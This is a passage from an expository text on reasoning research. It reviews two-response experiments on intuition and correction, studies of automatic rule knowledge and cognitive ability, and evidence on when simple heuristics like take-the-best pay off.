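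The two-response method tests the order directly. People first give the answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like. Bago and De Neys ran four such experiments with 419 people. To keep the first answer intuitive, they set a three-second deadline in one experiment; a separate group had needed slightly less than that just to read the question and click on an answer. In another, people had to remember a pattern of dots while they gave their first answer, which occupies the working memory that slow thinking needs. A third experiment combined the deadline and the dots, and in the fourth the researchers only asked for a quick answer.

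Each person solved problems like the one about the boxers, and logic problems in which the logical answer conflicts with what people believe. In one, people were told that all flowers need water and that roses need water, and had to judge whether it follows that roses are flowers. It does not follow, even though roses are flowers. The answers, averaged over the four experiments, were as follows.

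| First answer | Final answer | Group-size problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 57% | 48% |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 6% |
| Right | Right | 30% | 42% |
| Right | Wrong | 3% | 4% |

The first row supports the standard theory, since most people who began with the tempting answer kept it. The next two rows count against the theory, because when the final answer was right, the first answer had already been right 75 per cent of the time on the group-size problems and 88 per cent on the logic problems. The deadline and the dots did not make correct first answers less common.

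Some of the right first answers may have been lucky guesses, since people who guess between two options are right half the time. Bago and De Neys argue against this explanation by comparing these problems with easier versions in which the tempting answer is also the right one. People who were only guessing would do equally well on both, but people did much better on the easier versions, so not everyone was guessing, though some may have been. On the easier versions, the first answer was wrong 8 per cent of the time for group sizes and 23 per cent for logic. If all these errors were unlucky guesses, there should have been about as many lucky guesses on the harder versions. Luck would then account for about a quarter of the right first answers on the group-size problems (8 of 33 percentage points) and half of those on the logic problems (23 of 46).

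Later work avoids part of this difficulty. *The Smart System 1* (2019) presents seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem that also question whether sound reasoning needs correction. Hendrick, in *Rethinking Fast and Slow*, describes a study by Beucler and De Neys in which people had to find a word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". They had six to eight seconds to give a first answer while remembering a pattern. About 70 per cent of correct final answers were also the first answers, and people are unlikely to guess "cheese" by luck. The study shows that quick answers can be right, but not that a right intuition can beat a tempting wrong one, because these puzzles don't tempt people with a particular wrong answer.

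Neither the speed of an answer nor its correctness shows whether the person used a heuristic. In the boxer problem, the group sizes appeared last, together with the question. Someone who picks the larger group will be right every time while ignoring the description of the person. That rule uses only one cue, as does picking the group that the description fits. In the bat-and-ball problem, by contrast, someone who has learned to subtract the difference and halve the remainder gets 5 cents at once, (1.10 − 1.00) ÷ 2, without ignoring any information.

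Other psychologists doubt that people have intuitions about logic at all. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* calls for unusually strong evidence that they do, because most theories of reasoning do not treat logic or probability theory as the basis of ordinary thought. It recommends randomly varying the content of the problems, in case people are responding to particular words rather than the logic. Bago and De Neys did something similar. For any given problem, half the people saw the hard version and half saw the easy one, so differences in content cannot easily explain their results.

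### Rules that have become automatic

Stanovich explains right first answers while keeping much of the older theory. He argues that with enough practice a learned rule becomes automatic, as multiplying 3 by 4 is for most adults, and then belongs to System 1. People who have practiced a rule this much should detect a conflict very easily, and may give the right answer without first having to correct a wrong one.

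Burič tested this by giving 196 adults group-size and logic problems, some in which the tempting answer was wrong and others in which it was right. To measure mindware (knowledge of the rules) separately, he used neutral problems, which require the same rules but have no tempting answer. If people could solve these under a deadline while remembering a pattern of dots, he took it as a sign that the rule had become automatic. If they could solve them with unlimited time, they at least knew the rule.

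When the tempting answer was wrong, people solved only about one problem in four. Those who knew the rules did somewhat better. Knowledge of the rules, measured by neutral problems with unlimited time, correlated with avoiding the tempting answer at .20 for logic and .34 for group sizes. Automatic knowledge was no better a predictor, with correlations of .19 and .29, and it no longer predicted performance when Burič took the other measures into account.

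The main prediction was that people with more automatic knowledge would be better at detecting conflicts, but they were better on only one of the measures. Burič concludes that the results give the theory little support. The results do suggest that acquired knowledge reduces bias a little, since its correlation of .34 with accuracy accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

The test may have missed the people who matter most, those whose knowledge is fully automatic. Burič measured detection by how much slower or less confident people were when they answered a conflict problem wrongly than when they solved an easy one. People with automatic knowledge should rarely answer wrongly, so they provide little or no information for this measure. Burič also notes that they may feel no conflict, because the right answer comes to mind so strongly that nothing competes with it. Detection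 would then be weak in people who don't know the rule, strong in people who half know it, and weak again in people who have mastered it. A correlation could easily miss this pattern because it measures only linear relationships.

Research on children fits the idea that practice comes before accurate intuition. Petrova (2026), in *How cognitive ability and logical intuition evolve during middle and high school*, reports a study in which school students relied heavily on slow thinking to solve logical puzzles before their intuitions became accurate. In adults, by contrast, higher ability typically goes with more accurate first answers.

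### Better intuitions or more corrections?

Better reasoners could do better because they correct their wrong first answers or because their first answers are more often right. *The smart intuitor* (2020) found that cognitive capacity correlated .22 with correcting a wrong answer and .44 with giving the right answer at once. It concludes that smart reasoners "simply seem to have more accurate intuitions".

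The gap between the two correlations is probably exaggerated. Corrections made up only 6 to 10 per cent of answers in Bago and De Neys's experiments, and a person's tendency to correct answers is hard to measure accurately from one or two corrections. Poor measurement pulls a correlation towards zero. Even so, the correlation of .44 between ability and first answers is hard to reconcile with the view that ability matters only for correction.

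Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues (2018), in *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?*, asked people to judge some problems by logic or probability and others by belief, ignoring the other each time. When the two disagreed, people with high capacity found it easier to follow logic or probability, while people with low capacity found it easier to follow belief. For the high-capacity group, the numbers seem to have come to mind so readily that they interfered with judgments based on stereotypes.

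The result depends on the kind of problem. *Intuition and Deliberation in Fluid Intelligence Tests* used the two-response method with problems like those in intelligence tests, where people work out which shape comes next in an abstract pattern. Most correct final answers did come from correcting a wrong first answer, though over 20 per cent of the good reasoners were consistently right on their first answer. This makes sense if good intuitions come from practice, because most adults have met percentages and arguments many times, but each new pattern follows a rule they have to discover.

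Beucler and De Neys argue from such evidence that smarter people are better at intuition, and that training people's intuitions may be more useful than telling them to think harder. They report that instructions to stop and think improve answers only slightly, and that large payments for accuracy do little and sometimes do harm. In their analysis of many experiments, among people who were usually accurate, those who took longer over a problem were more likely to correct a wrong first answer, but this was not true among highly biased people.

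We would expect this last finding if many of the most biased people are like Fay. Someone who has never learned the rule gains little from extra time, which mainly helps people who know the rule but haven't applied it. But people decided for themselves how long to think, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if a highly biased person had to think for longer. It also doesn't show that deliberation is unimportant for able people, who may have needed years of it to build the intuitions they now rely on.

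### When the simple rule pays

Researchers designed nearly all these problems so that the tempting answer is wrong. Better reasoners will therefore avoid it more often, either because their first intuition is right or because they correct a wrong one. To find out whether they use fewer heuristics in general, we also need problems in which the heuristic is a good choice.

In some of Bröder's 2003 share-picking experiments, take-the-best earned more than combining several cues, and the more intelligent participants were more likely to use it. If people used heuristics mainly because they could not manage anything harder, the less intelligent participants should have used take-the-best more.

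The difference in intelligence was small. As in the experiment with a distracting task, the hard part was probably noticing that the cues did not need weighing.

Ability may therefore improve people's choice of rule without changing how often they use simple ones. Suppose Ivo and Jana each make 100 choices between shares. Take-the-best is the better rule for 50 of them, and weighing all the cues is better for the other 50. On each choice, the better rule has a 75 per cent chance of being right and the worse one 65 per cent. Ivo can't tell the two kinds of choice apart, so he uses take-the-best for half of each. Jana usually can, and uses it for 40 of the choices that suit it and 10 of those that don't. Both use take-the-best 50 times, but Jana can expect 73 right answers and Ivo 70.
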